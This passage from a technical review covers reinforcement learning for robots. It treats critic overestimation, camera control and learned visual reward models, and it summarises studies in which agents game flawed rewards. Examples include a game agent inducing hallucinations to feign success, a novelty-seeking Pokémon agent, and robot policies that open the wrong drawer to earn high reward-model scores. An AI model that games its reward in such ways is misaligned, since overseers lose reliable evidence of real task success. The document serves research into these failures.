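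In Whitehead and Ballard's model, the turned camera and the box are both sensor configurations, although the turned camera still gives a true picture of something. With the box, the reading no longer depends on the state of the world. The drawer robot's close-up view of wood grain comes near to that, because it looks the same whether the drawer is open or shut. If the estimate overrates that view, reinforcement favours it for the same reason that it would favour the box.

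A camera can produce only the images that its surroundings allow. With enough varied training images, or with the camera's measured position as an extra input, an estimator could learn that wood grain gives no information about the drawer. Such training would not help against the box, because the box can reproduce the exact images of a real success. An estimator that receives only these images must give the real and the false success the same value.

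The claw case falls between the two. The scene was real, but the evaluators could not reliably distinguish it from a grasp in the original images. Whether some reading outside the agent's control still separates real success from apparent success matters more here than whether the agent tampered with anything. The added white lines provided such a reading, as does *QT-Opt*'s pair of pictures.

Dharna and colleagues mention a video game agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game to feign success. This may be the nearest thing to a delusion box in practice. The game itself offered a way to change what appeared on the screen, so the agent did not have to break into the game's software.

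### A camera with no reward of its own

Designers can avoid rewarding the wrong views by not rewarding views at all. In *LEAP*, Gökbakan, Caron and Souères (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to find a goal on dangerous terrain. A single policy steered both the robot's body and a depth camera that could pan and tilt. The robot had no information about the goal's location, and a camera facing straight ahead would miss many of the pits and crossings.

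The reward depended only on where the body was. It included a bonus for reaching the goal, a penalty for falling and a small cost for time, but most of the guidance came from a progress term:

progress = (φ before the step − φ after the step) / φ at the standard starting point

Here φ is the minimum cost of a safe path to the goal. If the robot walks to a ledge to look over it and then walks back, φ returns to its old value and the total progress reward is zero. The robot loses only time, so looking is worthwhile only if it leads to a better route later.

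A second design choice made the camera's readings mean the same thing wherever the camera pointed. The software used the camera's known position and angle to enter each depth measurement on a map of the ground around the robot, so a pit got the same entry from whichever side the camera saw it. Gökbakan and colleagues introduced the map because a policy that learns directly from images performs worse when the camera first moves to an unfamiliar view, and so may never learn to move the camera. In the coffee example, the equivalent would be to convert the width of the surface into a depth in centimetres before estimating success.

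The experiment compared the learned camera control with a camera fixed straight ahead, a camera that swept back and forth in a preset pattern, and a policy that received the true map. Each figure is the percentage of attempts that reached the goal on terrain not used in training, averaged over five training runs.

| Camera | All terrains | Field of pillars |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 34.5 | 97.7 |
| Preset sweep | 74.2 | 75.0 |
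| Learned | 92.7 | 98.8 |
| True map supplied | 97.3 | 99.5 |

Among the pillars, the sweeping camera did worse than the fixed one because it kept turning away from obstacles that a level view already showed. It covered more of the scene, but the robot needed to see particular places at particular moments. When the policy received the true map, it did not need the camera, which drifted into a corner of its range and stayed there. This supports the claim that the other policy moved its camera to get information it needed. The ranking also held, with success rates of 38, 79, 92 and 94 per cent, when the policies steered a more realistic simulated robot whose legs could slip.

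This success depended on a trustworthy reward. The simulator calculated φ from the true terrain and the goal's true position, but a robot in an unknown place would have neither. If a visual reward model had supplied the progress signal instead, the policy could have learned to point the camera wherever the model overestimated progress.

### Extra sensors for the critic

On a real robot, designers can often install sensors in the training area that the finished robot will have to do without. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, give these extra readings to the critic but not to the policy. Their method, called AAWR, trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those that turned out better than usual. It maximises the average of

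exp(A(s, z, a)/β) · log π(a | z)

The policy π chooses an action a based on z, a summary of the robot's recent sensor readings. The state s includes hidden facts, such as where a toy is. The advantage A is the critic's value for the action minus its value for the situation, and β controls how strongly the weights favour good actions.

The derivation includes s because the standard theory behind this kind of training assumes that the agent sees everything relevant. A robot with limited sensors doesn't, but the pair (s, z) contains everything relevant. Hu and colleagues therefore apply the theory to the pair, with the one requirement that the policy choose its actions from z. The resulting advantage is a function of the pair, so a critic that receives only z cannot compute it.

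They also show that a critic without the extra sensors generally cannot learn even the correct averages for z by training on its own predictions. In Whitehead and Ballard's row of positions, for example, the correct average for the shared reading was 3,024, but the critic settled at 2,688 and also got s3 and s4 wrong. With a position sensor, the critic could distinguish s2 from s5 and learn the true values. The policy could keep its ambiguous reading, since moving right is the best action in both places.

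In four tests on a real arm, the policy had to use a wrist camera to find a toy among shelves and cabinets, then hand over to π0, a general-purpose robot policy, to grasp it. During training, the critic also received the outline of the toy in the image. The search score rewards getting the toy into view, approaching it and keeping it in view. "Ordinary critic" refers to the same method without the extra information, and "scripted" refers to a hand-programmed search of every hiding place.

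| Task | Search score: AAWR | Ordinary critic | Scripted | Steps: AAWR | Scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshelf, toy pineapple or duck, first version | 92.4 | 79.6 | 64.2 | 37 | 105 |
| Bookshelf, second version | 81.3 | 62.6 | 96.0 | 27 | 107 |
| Shelf and cabinet | 78.2 | 52.3 | 52.8 | 46 | 183 |
| Shelf, cabinet and floor shelf | 73.2 | 33.2 | 78.2 | 43 | 297 |

AAWR beat the ordinary critic on every search score, and the scripted search was far slower. On the second bookshelf task, the scripted search scored much better than AAWR at searching, but π0 then grasped the toy in only 22 per cent of attempts, compared with 44 per cent after AAWR. These percentages would fit 4 and 8 successes in 18 attempts, so the difference could be luck. Still, it suggests that a search can bring an object into view without giving the robot a view from which it can grasp the object.

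The extra sensors also helped when nothing was hidden. In a simulated task where the camera always showed the object clearly, AAWR again beat the ordinary critic. Hu and colleagues suspect this is because the ordinary critic had to learn to locate the object from pixels, while AAWR's critic received the position directly. Some of the improvement in the other tasks probably has the same cause, rather than coming from resolving ambiguous readings.

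In another simulated task, giving the extra information to the critic worked better than giving it to an expert policy for a second policy to copy. Hu and colleagues trained the expert with the object's true position, then trained a policy with only a camera to copy it. The expert went straight to the object, so the copy had no searching behaviour to learn from. The copy headed for the middle of the workspace, missed objects in the corners and levelled off at 80 per cent success. AAWR learned to scan the workspace and reached 100 per cent.

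### Rewarding a camera for better predictions

A camera can also have its own reward, based on how useful its images are for predicting something else. In *Eye, Robot* (Kerr, Hari and colleagues, 2025), the images are used to predict the movement of a human-controlled arm. The robot, EyeRobot, has an arm and a separate camera that turns like an eyeball. The researchers recorded people operating the arm while a 360-degree camera filmed the scene, so they could simulate any direction of gaze afterwards.

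Two policies were then trained together on these recordings. The hand policy predicted the operator's next movements from the eye's current view. The eye policy received more reward the closer the predicted hand path was to the recorded one. The eye could not change the recorded path, so its policy could increase its reward only by finding views that improved the hand policy's predictions.

EyeRobot's eye learned to search for a towel, look at it during the grasp and then turn to the bucket where the towel had to go. When the task was to pick up an eraser and place it on a shelf, EyeRobot succeeded in 60 per cent of trials and a wrist camera in 100 per cent. But when somebody moved the shelf after the grasp, EyeRobot placed the eraser correctly every time and the wrist camera succeeded in only 10 per cent of trials, because it could not look for the shelf while the arm was busy.

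The main version of EyeRobot was first trained with a reward for centring objects in view. A version without this stage still learned to search, and it succeeded on the towel task 62 per cent of the time instead of 72, a difference within the reported margins of error. Designers can thus start training with a simple viewing reward and then remove it, so that it no longer influences where the camera looks.

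A robot can sometimes make good predictions without a good view. Kerr and colleagues found that the robot sometimes looked left, saw no towel and grasped at an average position on the right without looking there. The recordings contained few towels near the edges of the workspace, so this guess was often close enough to the operator's movement to earn a good reward, but on the real robot it could miss. The reward depended on matching the recorded movements, so it reflected success at picking up towels only indirectly.

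*Learning to Look by Self-Prediction* (Grimes, Modayil and colleagues) used a prediction target that needs no human demonstrations. A network learned to predict the future readings of one robot sensor from camera images, and the camera received more reward when the network's error was smaller. The camera learned to frame the sensor precisely at a particular place in the image, even though the reward was noisy because the network was still learning.

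This worked because the network had to predict the robot's sensor, and the camera could not make that sensor's readings simpler by looking elsewhere. A blank wall would have given the network no information about the sensor. If the camera had instead had to make its own images predictable, it could have pointed at a blank wall, much as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent would have used the delusion box. If the same policy had also controlled the robot's body, it might have earned a high reward by holding still so that the sensor never changed. A well-framed sensor is also useful only for tasks that depend on that sensor.

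### Which sensing rewards stay tied to the task

Designers often add a reward bonus for what a robot's camera sees, such as for keeping an object visible or covering new ground. Gökbakan and colleagues cite two studies in which such bonuses did not improve task performance. In a 2018 study by Cheng, Agarwal and Fragkiadaki, a robot that handled objects on a table while controlling its camera did better when trained on the task reward alone than with an added bonus for visibility. In a 2026 study by Malczyk, Kulkarni and Alexis, a bonus for gaining information led a drone to map more of its surroundings but not to reach its goal more often. Gökbakan and colleagues did not test a bonus on their own walking robot.

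Rewards for novelty can do more damage. Dharna and colleagues describe how Whidden trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red* with a reward for each screen that differed enough from all earlier ones. The agent left the first room quickly, then stopped in the starting town, where animated flowers and water produced new screens endlessly. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. The original reward helped only while finding new images required moving through the game.

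One way to compare rewards is to check how each changes when only the camera moves. A body-position reward like LEAP's does not change, so looking can raise it only through what the robot does afterwards. A prediction reward rises only if the new view contains more information about a target that the camera cannot affect. It stays tied to the task if the task depends on that target and the predictor cannot predict it without looking. A bonus for visibility, coverage or novelty rises whether or not the robot needs what it sees. Such a bonus can still help where the robot would otherwise never find the goal, but it continues to reward looking after looking has stopped being useful.

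A frozen reward model that scores the camera's own images is the riskiest of these. Its score can rise when the camera moves to a view with no information about the task, such as wood grain or an empty mug seen from a lowered camera. Whitehead and Ballard's agent also sought out high-scoring views, but this was fairly safe only because each score was checked against what happened next, and the sequence ended in a reward that no view could change.

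## Critics that overrate their own policy's actions

A robot can receive a correct reward and still learn the wrong behaviour if its prediction of future reward is wrong. Suppose a position sensor gives the drawer robot a reward of 1 when the drawer is open and 0 before that. This reward gives no guidance while the arm is reaching for the handle, so the robot needs a critic to compare possible next movements. If the critic rates a bad movement highly, training will favour that movement even though the sensor's reward is always correct.

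### How a critic learns from its own predictions

A critic usually learns partly from its own later predictions. If the robot takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the target for the critic's value Q(s, a) is

y = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the next action. This is called *bootstrapping*. It lets the critic learn before an attempt ends, but it also copies errors backwards. If Q(s′, a′) is too high by 1 and γ is 0.9, the target for the step before is too high by 0.9, and the target for the step before that by 0.81.

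Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, show how small errors build up. Each update leaves a residual error δ, so the critic learns the expected discounted sum of r − δ instead of r. If γ is 0.99 and δ is −0.01 at every step, the critic's value is too high by 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, which equals the robot's reward for opening the drawer.

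### Why the highest of several noisy values is usually too high

In Q-learning, the target uses whichever next action has the highest value:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that using the highest estimated action value in the next state s′ makes the target too high on average, even if the critic's errors are as often negative as positive. Suppose m actions are available in s′, all with the same true value, and the critic's errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. Each estimate is then correct on average, but the highest one probably has a positive error.

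To find the average excess, rescale each error x to u = (x + ε)/(2ε), which is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of m such numbers is below u only if all m of them are, which has probability uᵐ. Its density is therefore m·uᵐ⁻¹, and its average is

∫₀¹ u · m·uᵐ⁻¹ du = m/(m + 1)

Converting back to the original scale gives the expected excess:

2ε · m/(m + 1) − ε = ε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

With ten actions and ε = 1, the excess is 9/11, or about 0.82. A discount of 0.9 reduces this to about 0.74 per backup (each update of one value from the next). If the same bias recurs at every later step, the total approaches 0.74/(1 − 0.9), or about 7.4, even though no true value can exceed 1 in a task whose only reward is 1 for finishing.

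Overestimation is worst when all the actions are equally good. It is zero when the best action is so far ahead that its range of error does not overlap with any other's. Thrun and Schwartz expected more overestimation in navigation, where many small movements are about equally good, than in games with few good moves. A robot arm can reach a handle along many nearly identical paths, so it probably resembles navigation in this respect.

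An equal excess on every action would be harmless because it would not change which action has the highest value. However, bootstrapping gives a larger excess to actions further from the goal. The action that reaches the goal is worth 1, and there is no later action for the critic to overestimate. The action one step earlier should be worth γ, but its value becomes γ(1 + c), where c is the excess of 0.82. With γ = 0.9, this is 1.64, so the earlier action has a higher value than the one that reaches the goal. Thrun and Schwartz expect learning to fail in this way whenever γ is greater than 1/(1 + c), which is 0.55 here. If ε were 0.1, this limit would rise to about 0.92.

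They tested the prediction on a simulated robot that had to get around an obstacle to reach a goal, using five possible movements. Even with their most successful learning method, the robot failed completely when the discount factor was 0.98 or higher. With one type of neural network, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although the largest reward was 1.

The figure of 7.4 depends on the errors being independent. If the critic made the same error for all ten actions, picking the highest value would add no excess. A neural network uses many of the same weights for every action, so its errors are probably partly shared. Thrun and Schwartz acknowledge that such dependence is likely to change the amount of overestimation and is hard to quantify.

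### Measured gaps in continuous control

A motor can turn at any speed within its range, so a robot cannot compare the critic's values for every possible action. Actor-critic methods instead train a policy, the actor, by repeatedly adjusting it to raise the value the critic assigns to its actions.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that updating a policy using a learned critic also leads to overestimation. They compare two small updates to the same policy, one guided by the critic and one by the true values. The critic assigns a higher value to the policy it guided, but the policy guided by the true values performs better. If the critic does not underestimate the better policy on average, it must overestimate the one it guided. The overestimation from one update may be tiny, but it can grow over many updates because the policy's overrated actions are used to compute the critic's later targets.

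In one experiment, researchers trained a standard actor-critic method for a million steps on two simulated walking robots, one with a single leg and one with two. They averaged the critic's values over 10,000 states and compared the average with the discounted rewards that the current policy collected in 1,000 test episodes. The critic's values were clearly too high on both robots.

An older remedy comes from van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, which uses two estimators. If one picks the action and the other supplies its value, a lucky error in the first estimator does not inflate the target. Fujimoto and colleagues found that this reduced overestimation but did not eliminate it, since their two critics learned from the same stored experience and were not fully independent. They therefore used the lower of the two values:

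y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

If the two critics' errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε, the lower of their estimates is on average ε/3 too low for any fixed action. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites experiments that confirm this underestimation. Fujimoto and colleagues consider it a lesser problem than overestimation, because the policy avoids underrated actions and so does not spread their errors to other values.

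These experiments show that critics overestimate the value of their policy's actions, but not that performance falls below its earlier level. The simulated robots started untrained, so overestimation may only have slowed their progress or limited how well they eventually walked.

### Learning from a fixed record

The problem is more serious in offline reinforcement learning, where a robot learns only from recorded data. Suppose a log contains pulls on a drawer handle with forces between 5 and 20 newtons, and harder pulls opened the drawer more often. A critic fitted to this log might extend the trend and give its highest value to a pull of 60 newtons, although the gripper slips above 30. Bootstrapping would then raise the values of the movements that lead up to this pull. Training longer on the same log would not correct this error, because the log contains no pull of 60 newtons.

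*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this *extrapolation error* and addresses it by restricting the policy to actions similar to those in the data. A generative model learns which actions the data is likely to contain in each state and proposes some of them, and the critic helps choose among these.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) changes the critic instead. Training lowers the values of actions that the policy favours, while the usual updates on recorded steps keep the values of recorded actions near their targets. This is meant to produce a lower bound on the true value. However, the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that such critics' estimates tend to be much too low. In the drawer example, this training would remove the high value of the 60-newton pull, but it might also make the robot avoid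 a 22-newton pull that would have worked.

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that the algorithms then current, when trained on recorded play from several Atari games, could perform worse than the policy that collected the data. The algorithms that performed best also had stable value estimates, which suggests that extrapolation error was part of the cause.

*GoldenStart* (2026) measured how much a critic overrates its policy when the policy is more or less free to depart from the data. In a small test environment, training combined the critic's values with a penalty for departing from recorded actions. With a penalty weight of 100, the critic's value exceeded the true return by 0.4. The excess grew to 1.1 at a weight of 10, 7.0 at a weight of 1, and 10.0 with no penalty. For comparison, the policy with the strongest penalty earned a return of 9.3.

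### Which errors the agent can correct

How long an overestimate lasts depends on what the critic learns from next. Suppose the drawer robot can use a familiar grip, correctly valued at 0.5, or a new grip that the critic values at 0.9 but that always fails. The policy selects the new grip. If the critic learns from the position sensor, each failed attempt gives a true reward of 0 and moves the estimate, say, a tenth of the way towards 0. After six failures, the value of the new grip is about 0.48, and the robot returns to the familiar one.

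If the critic learns only from an old log that doesn't include the new grip, its estimate for that grip stays at 0.9, and every robot that uses this critic will prefer the new grip. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states that standard algorithms trained this way "have no chance to correct" the values of such actions.

The error can also persist if the robot keeps practising but a reward model replaces the sensor. Suppose this model gives 0.9 to any image of the new grip, whether or not the drawer opens. Each failure then reinforces the critic's estimate of 0.9. Because the critic's predictions match its rewards perfectly, comparing the two would not reveal the reward model's error. Only measuring whether the drawer opened can reveal it.

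True rewards correct overestimates more reliably than underestimates. The policy tries an overrated action often, so it soon collects evidence that the action's value is too high. If the critic underrates a good action, the policy avoids it, and the error may last longer than an overestimate would. This is a drawback of the preference for low estimates that Fujimoto and colleagues defend, although underestimates do spread less.

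Correcting an overestimate on a real robot also requires real failures. Six failed grips on a drawer may be acceptable, but even one attempt may not be if the overrated action could break the handle.

### When true rewards do not correct the critic

Q-learning is guaranteed to reach the correct values only if the robot keeps trying different actions. A robot that permanently gives up a good grip after two unlucky attempts will not discover its mistake. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual way to keep the robot exploring, which is to take a random action some of the time.

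Perceptual aliasing can also undo corrections. In Whitehead and Ballard's row of positions, the policy kept oscillating even though every reward was correct, because two positions shared a value.

A neural network can produce a similar problem without aliasing, because an update for one state changes the values of others. For example, suppose a critic has one adjustable number, w, and assigns the value w to one state and 2w to the next, after which the attempt ends. All rewards are 0, so w should be 0. If w starts at 1 and γ is 0.9, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so training raises w. This also raises the value of the second state, which raises the next target. If the critic trains only on the transition from the first state to the second, w grows without limit.

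Training on the final step would pull w back towards 0, because the target there is 0. With ordinary gradient updates, w shrinks if the critic trains on the final step more than a fifth as often as on the step before it. The rewards are correct either way, so the critic's recovery depends on how often training includes the step that reveals the error. Engineers often compute targets from a slowly changing copy of the critic. This can keep a target from moving with every update, but in this example w would still grow if training omitted the final step.

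Human help can make it harder to tell which actions deserve credit. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a real robot arm whose operator could take over when it was about to fail. When the operator rescued an attempt, the reward for success also raised the critic's values for the mistakes that had made the rescue necessary. With a standard training method, the critic's values during these mistakes exceeded the observed return by 0.019 to 0.114. If those returns include the operator's rescue, the values were probably even further above what the robot would have earned alone.

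Liu and colleagues corrected the critic by comparing its values for the robot's action and the operator's action when the operator took over. If the robot's action had the higher value, training subtracted the difference from the critic's targets for the faulty stretch, with the largest reduction near its end. Average success over five tasks rose from 58.0 to 82.5 per cent. However, the method also trained the policy directly to imitate the operator's corrections, so the better critic may account for only part of the improvement.

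### Value functions for vision-language-action policies

Many robots now run on *vision-language-action* policies, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers usually train them to imitate people who operate the robot by remote control. Imitation does not teach the policy which of the recorded actions worked best, so researchers have added learned value functions.

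*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy from the company Physical Intelligence. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and a value function learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failed attempts. The value function learns from the recorded outcome of each attempt and does not bootstrap. For every recorded action, the software estimates whether the following steps went better than the value function had predicted. The policy learns to imitate every recorded action, given a label that marks it as better or worse. When the robot works, engineers set the label to "better".

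This design avoids much of the overestimation described above. The value function only sorts actions that a robot or a person has already taken, so training never searches for the untried action with the highest value. After each round of practice, engineers refit the value function to all the data collected so far, including new human labels. If an error in the values leads the policy to adopt a bad movement, failed attempts in the next round can expose the error.

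Practice more than doubled the robots' successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved their failure rate. After two rounds on a stricter test, which required folding a T-shirt with its collar facing up, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Amin and colleagues give examples where the predicted value drops at a visible mistake and rises as the task advances, but they do not report measuring the gap between predicted value and success.

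The paper acknowledges two limits on how far practice can correct the values. The method assumes that the robot's camera images and joint readings reveal the complete state of the world, which is not true in general. Exploration relies mostly on random variation in the policy and on human interventions, so the robot may never try a good approach that differs greatly from its usual one.

Another drawback of learning from complete attempts is that the predictions reflect a mixture of old and new behaviour. *ALOE* (2026) argues that value signals based on the average quality of past behaviour do not match the current policy. Its critic bootstraps to evaluate the current policy and combines estimates cautiously to limit overestimation. *SeeQ* (2026) considers a critic whose targets use the best of N actions sampled from the policy, which makes it more useful for finding improvements. But Thrun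 and Schwartz's formula applies too, with N in place of m. If the errors are independent and uniform, choosing the best of 16 equally good actions inflates the estimate of the next value by about 0.88ε.

### Choosing the highest-rated action

A critic can also guide a vision-language-action policy without retraining it. The policy proposes several short sequences of movements, and the robot carries out the one the critic scores highest. Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, tested this with 4, 8 or 16 proposals on MolmoAct2, a large policy, in four sets of simulated tasks with altered visual conditions. They also used the same frozen critics to fine-tune the policy, and to make small adjustments to its movements while it generated them. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

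| Task set | No critic | Highest-rated proposal | Fine-tuned with the critic | Nudged by the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.4 | 10.4 | 53.8 | 76.4 |
| Object | 83.0 | 1.0 | 59.6 | 83.8 |
| Spatial | 75.8 | 5.8 | 58.4 | 77.4 |
| LIBERO-10 | 65.8 | 0.2 | 53.2 | 67.0 |

As the number of proposals grew, the critic predicted a larger advantage for the chosen actions while success collapsed. The critic must have consistently favoured bad proposals, because random ratings would have meant choosing a proposal at random, which is the same as using the policy without a critic. Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to selecting actions in regions where the critic had too little data to be reliable.

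Selection could do so much damage, even though every proposal came from a policy that usually succeeded, because its effect compounds over successive decisions. Choosing the best of four proposals can make any particular one at most four times as common at each decision. Over an attempt of 20 decisions, though, a particular sequence of movements can become up to 4²⁰, or about a trillion, times as common, so a rare chain of bad choices can become typical.

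The critics also had a safeguard against overestimation. Each critic was a group of ten networks, and its value estimate was the average of their outputs minus half the standard deviation, so differences between the outputs lowered the estimate. *GUARD* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty to reduce the exploitation of extrapolation errors. The penalty works only if the networks' outputs differ where they are wrong, and networks trained on the same attempts can make the same error.

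This result comes close to the failure defined at the start, but some of the evidence is missing. Kim and colleagues showed that their critics gave higher values to successful attempts than to failed ones, but only with a smaller policy on the standard version of the tasks. In that test, they used the critics to choose actions as the robot worked, without reinforcing those actions. Fine-tuning does reinforce actions, and it lowered the larger policy's success by 13 to 23 percentage points. However, Kim and colleagues suspect that the larger policy needs more training time than they had to fine-tune stably, so the critic may not be the main cause. Fine-tuning the smaller policy improved success on three of the four standard task sets.

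*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar mismatch when it compared ways of following a critic's gradient. The variant whose actions had the highest estimated values performed poorly. Its actions were also the furthest from the ones the critic rated highest among the policy's own proposals, which suggests that the variant was exploiting the critic's errors on actions outside the data.

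Other critics have improved performance. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, trained a simple value estimator on successful and failed attempts and used it to choose among a policy's proposals. Success at pushing a plate rose from 26.7 to 44.3 per cent, though not every task improved. Kim and colleagues found that nudging raised success on a real arm from 66.7 to 84.0 per cent over 75 attempts.

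A frozen critic can remain useful after a policy has trained on it. In *OVOGO* (2026), a policy trained with a frozen critic succeeded in 68.2 per cent of simulated attempts. When the same critic then chose among the trained policy's proposals, success rose to 70.4 per cent. If training had mainly taught the policy to exploit the critic's errors, this selection would probably have lowered success.

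## Learned visual rewards in robot training

When no sensor can measure success, engineers can use a visual reward model. A camera films the robot attempting the task, and software passes some of the frames and a written instruction to the reward model, which returns a score. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make the movements in high-scoring attempts more likely, and the robot tries again. The reward model normally stays frozen. Nobody checks each attempt, since the model is used to avoid that work, so practice alone cannot expose the model's errors.

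### High scores without success

In an early simulated case from *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu et al., 2023), a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal region together instead of one at a time. A reward model learned this preference from 150 rankings of three videos each, made by a simulated person with access to the true reward. After 350 rounds of training, the policy scored highly under the reward model, but its true success rate was still near zero.

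The fault lay in the reward model, which put much of its weight on the arm and the background instead of the objects. The policy received the exact positions of the objects, so poor perception did not cause the failure, and the same learning algorithm reached a success rate of about 70 per cent with the true reward. Doubling the number of rankings to 300 improved the policy only slightly. Tian and colleagues got much better results by using the 150 rankings to learn which image features matter, then rewarding the robot for matching a good demonstration in those features.

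This case does not fully meet the definition of deterioration, because the robot's success rate was near zero at the start and had little room to fall. The reward model was also weak before any policy trained on it, with an average rank correlation of only 0.38 between its scores over the course of a video and the true reward.

### Reward models for many tasks

A reward model trained on 150 rankings for one task is unlikely to learn which parts of an image matter. Two reward models from 2026 instead learned from large collections of robot videos, so that engineers could apply them to new tasks without further training.

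In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to watch a whole attempt and score it from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). They had to create examples of failure because most recorded robot data show successes. One method kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for example, shows only partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and none if it is to clean the pot. Another cut successful videos short.

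On a real robot arm, training with rewards from RoboReward-8B, the larger version, raised success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel from 5 to 50 per cent, and at opening a drawer from 10 to 80 per cent. When a person rewarded each success instead, training reached 75 per cent on the towel task and 90 per cent on the drawer.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. In three simulated tasks, they trained policies on reward models of varying accuracy and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy on stored videos and the policy's eventual performance. They concluded that accuracy on stored videos is a good indication of how useful a reward model will be in training.

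*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates, for every video frame, how far the task has progressed and how likely it is that the robot has succeeded. In a successful demonstration with T frames, the progress target for frame t is t/T, and the success target is 1 only at the end. Failed attempts have no such obvious targets, so the model also learns to pick the better of two videos, and a failed attempt can serve as the worse one. Some pairs include a video of a different task from the one in the instruction, and that video's progress target is 0.

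Liang and colleagues used the two reward models to fine-tune π0, a general-purpose robot policy, on a real arm. Success rose from 20 to 85 per cent with Robometer but only to 55 per cent with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot had done something other than the task, such as picking up the wrong object. In this set-up a high score also ended the attempt, so the robot stopped early and training reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20 to 70 per cent with Robometer and stayed at 20 per cent with RoboReward. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

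Training on RoboReward still made the robot better at the single-stage task. An engineer who watched only the success rate would have concluded that the reward model worked, though not very well.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In the October 2026 preprint *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues counted wrong-object failures separately. In their main simulated task, a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer started partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the upper drawer opened more than 20 millimetres further. These labels came from the simulator's record of the drawers, so they measure outcomes.

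The policy was a diffusion policy, which generates each short sequence of movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. It had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it for 5,040 attempts per training run. The reward was either Robometer's last-frame estimate of the probability of success or the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. They tested the original and fine-tuned policies on the same 512 starting conditions.

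Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Reward during training | Training runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with early stopping | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

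The task, policy and learning algorithm were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the reward. The small rise under true completion is within the margin of error. Three more training runs each for Robometer and true completion gave similar results. Over all eight runs per reward, wrong-drawer failures were 8.3 points (±3.3) higher with Robometer than with true completion.

The row for early stopping uses the method that Liang and colleagues recommend for practice on real robots. The robot receives a penalty at every time step, reduced by its estimated progress, until Robometer's success probability passes 0.6 and the attempt ends. In a separate set of drawer attempts, the probability passed this threshold in 89 per cent of wrong-drawer failures but only 73 per cent of successes. It also passed earlier in the failures, at step 236 of 300 on average instead of step 295, so opening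 the wrong drawer was a quicker way to end the penalties.

For a second starting policy, on a different cabinet layout, Luo and colleagues compared 2,560 pairs of attempts from before and after training on Robometer. Most of the extra failures came from attempts that had opened neither drawer far enough before training. In 189 pairs, such an attempt became a wrong-drawer failure, while only 45 successes did. In another 302 pairs, an attempt that had opened neither drawer far enough became a success, so training had mostly replaced attempts that achieved little with attempts that opened some drawer.

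Success rose in every row of the table, so none of these results meets the full definition of deterioration. Whether the robot improved overall depends on how much harm a mistake does. If opening the wrong drawer does as much harm as opening the right one does good, the policy trained on Robometer is slightly worse than the original.

The effect also appeared on a physical arm in front of a matching cabinet. Luo and colleagues ran the policies without further training, with 120 trials for the original and 120 for each reward. The original opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials, the policies trained on Robometer in 24.2 per cent, and those trained on true completion in 10.0 per cent. The gap between the two rewards is 14.2 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so its size is much less certain than its direction. Success rose from 10.8 per cent to 17.5 per cent with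 Robometer and to 20.0 per cent with true completion, but these differences could be due to chance.

### Why the accuracy check passes

Engineers often test a reward model by its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the original policy's 512 attempts, but only 0.539 when comparing successes with wrong-drawer failures.

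The overall figure hides this weakness because wrong-drawer failures were a minority. Of the 424 failures, 72 opened the wrong drawer and 352 did neither task. The overall AUROC is the average of the figures for the two groups, weighted by their size:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if every wrong-drawer failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. With the second starting policy, Robometer did tend to score wrong-drawer failures above successes. Over all the attempts from that study, including those made during training, the AUROC for successes against wrong-drawer failures was 0.372, but the overall AUROC was 0.813.

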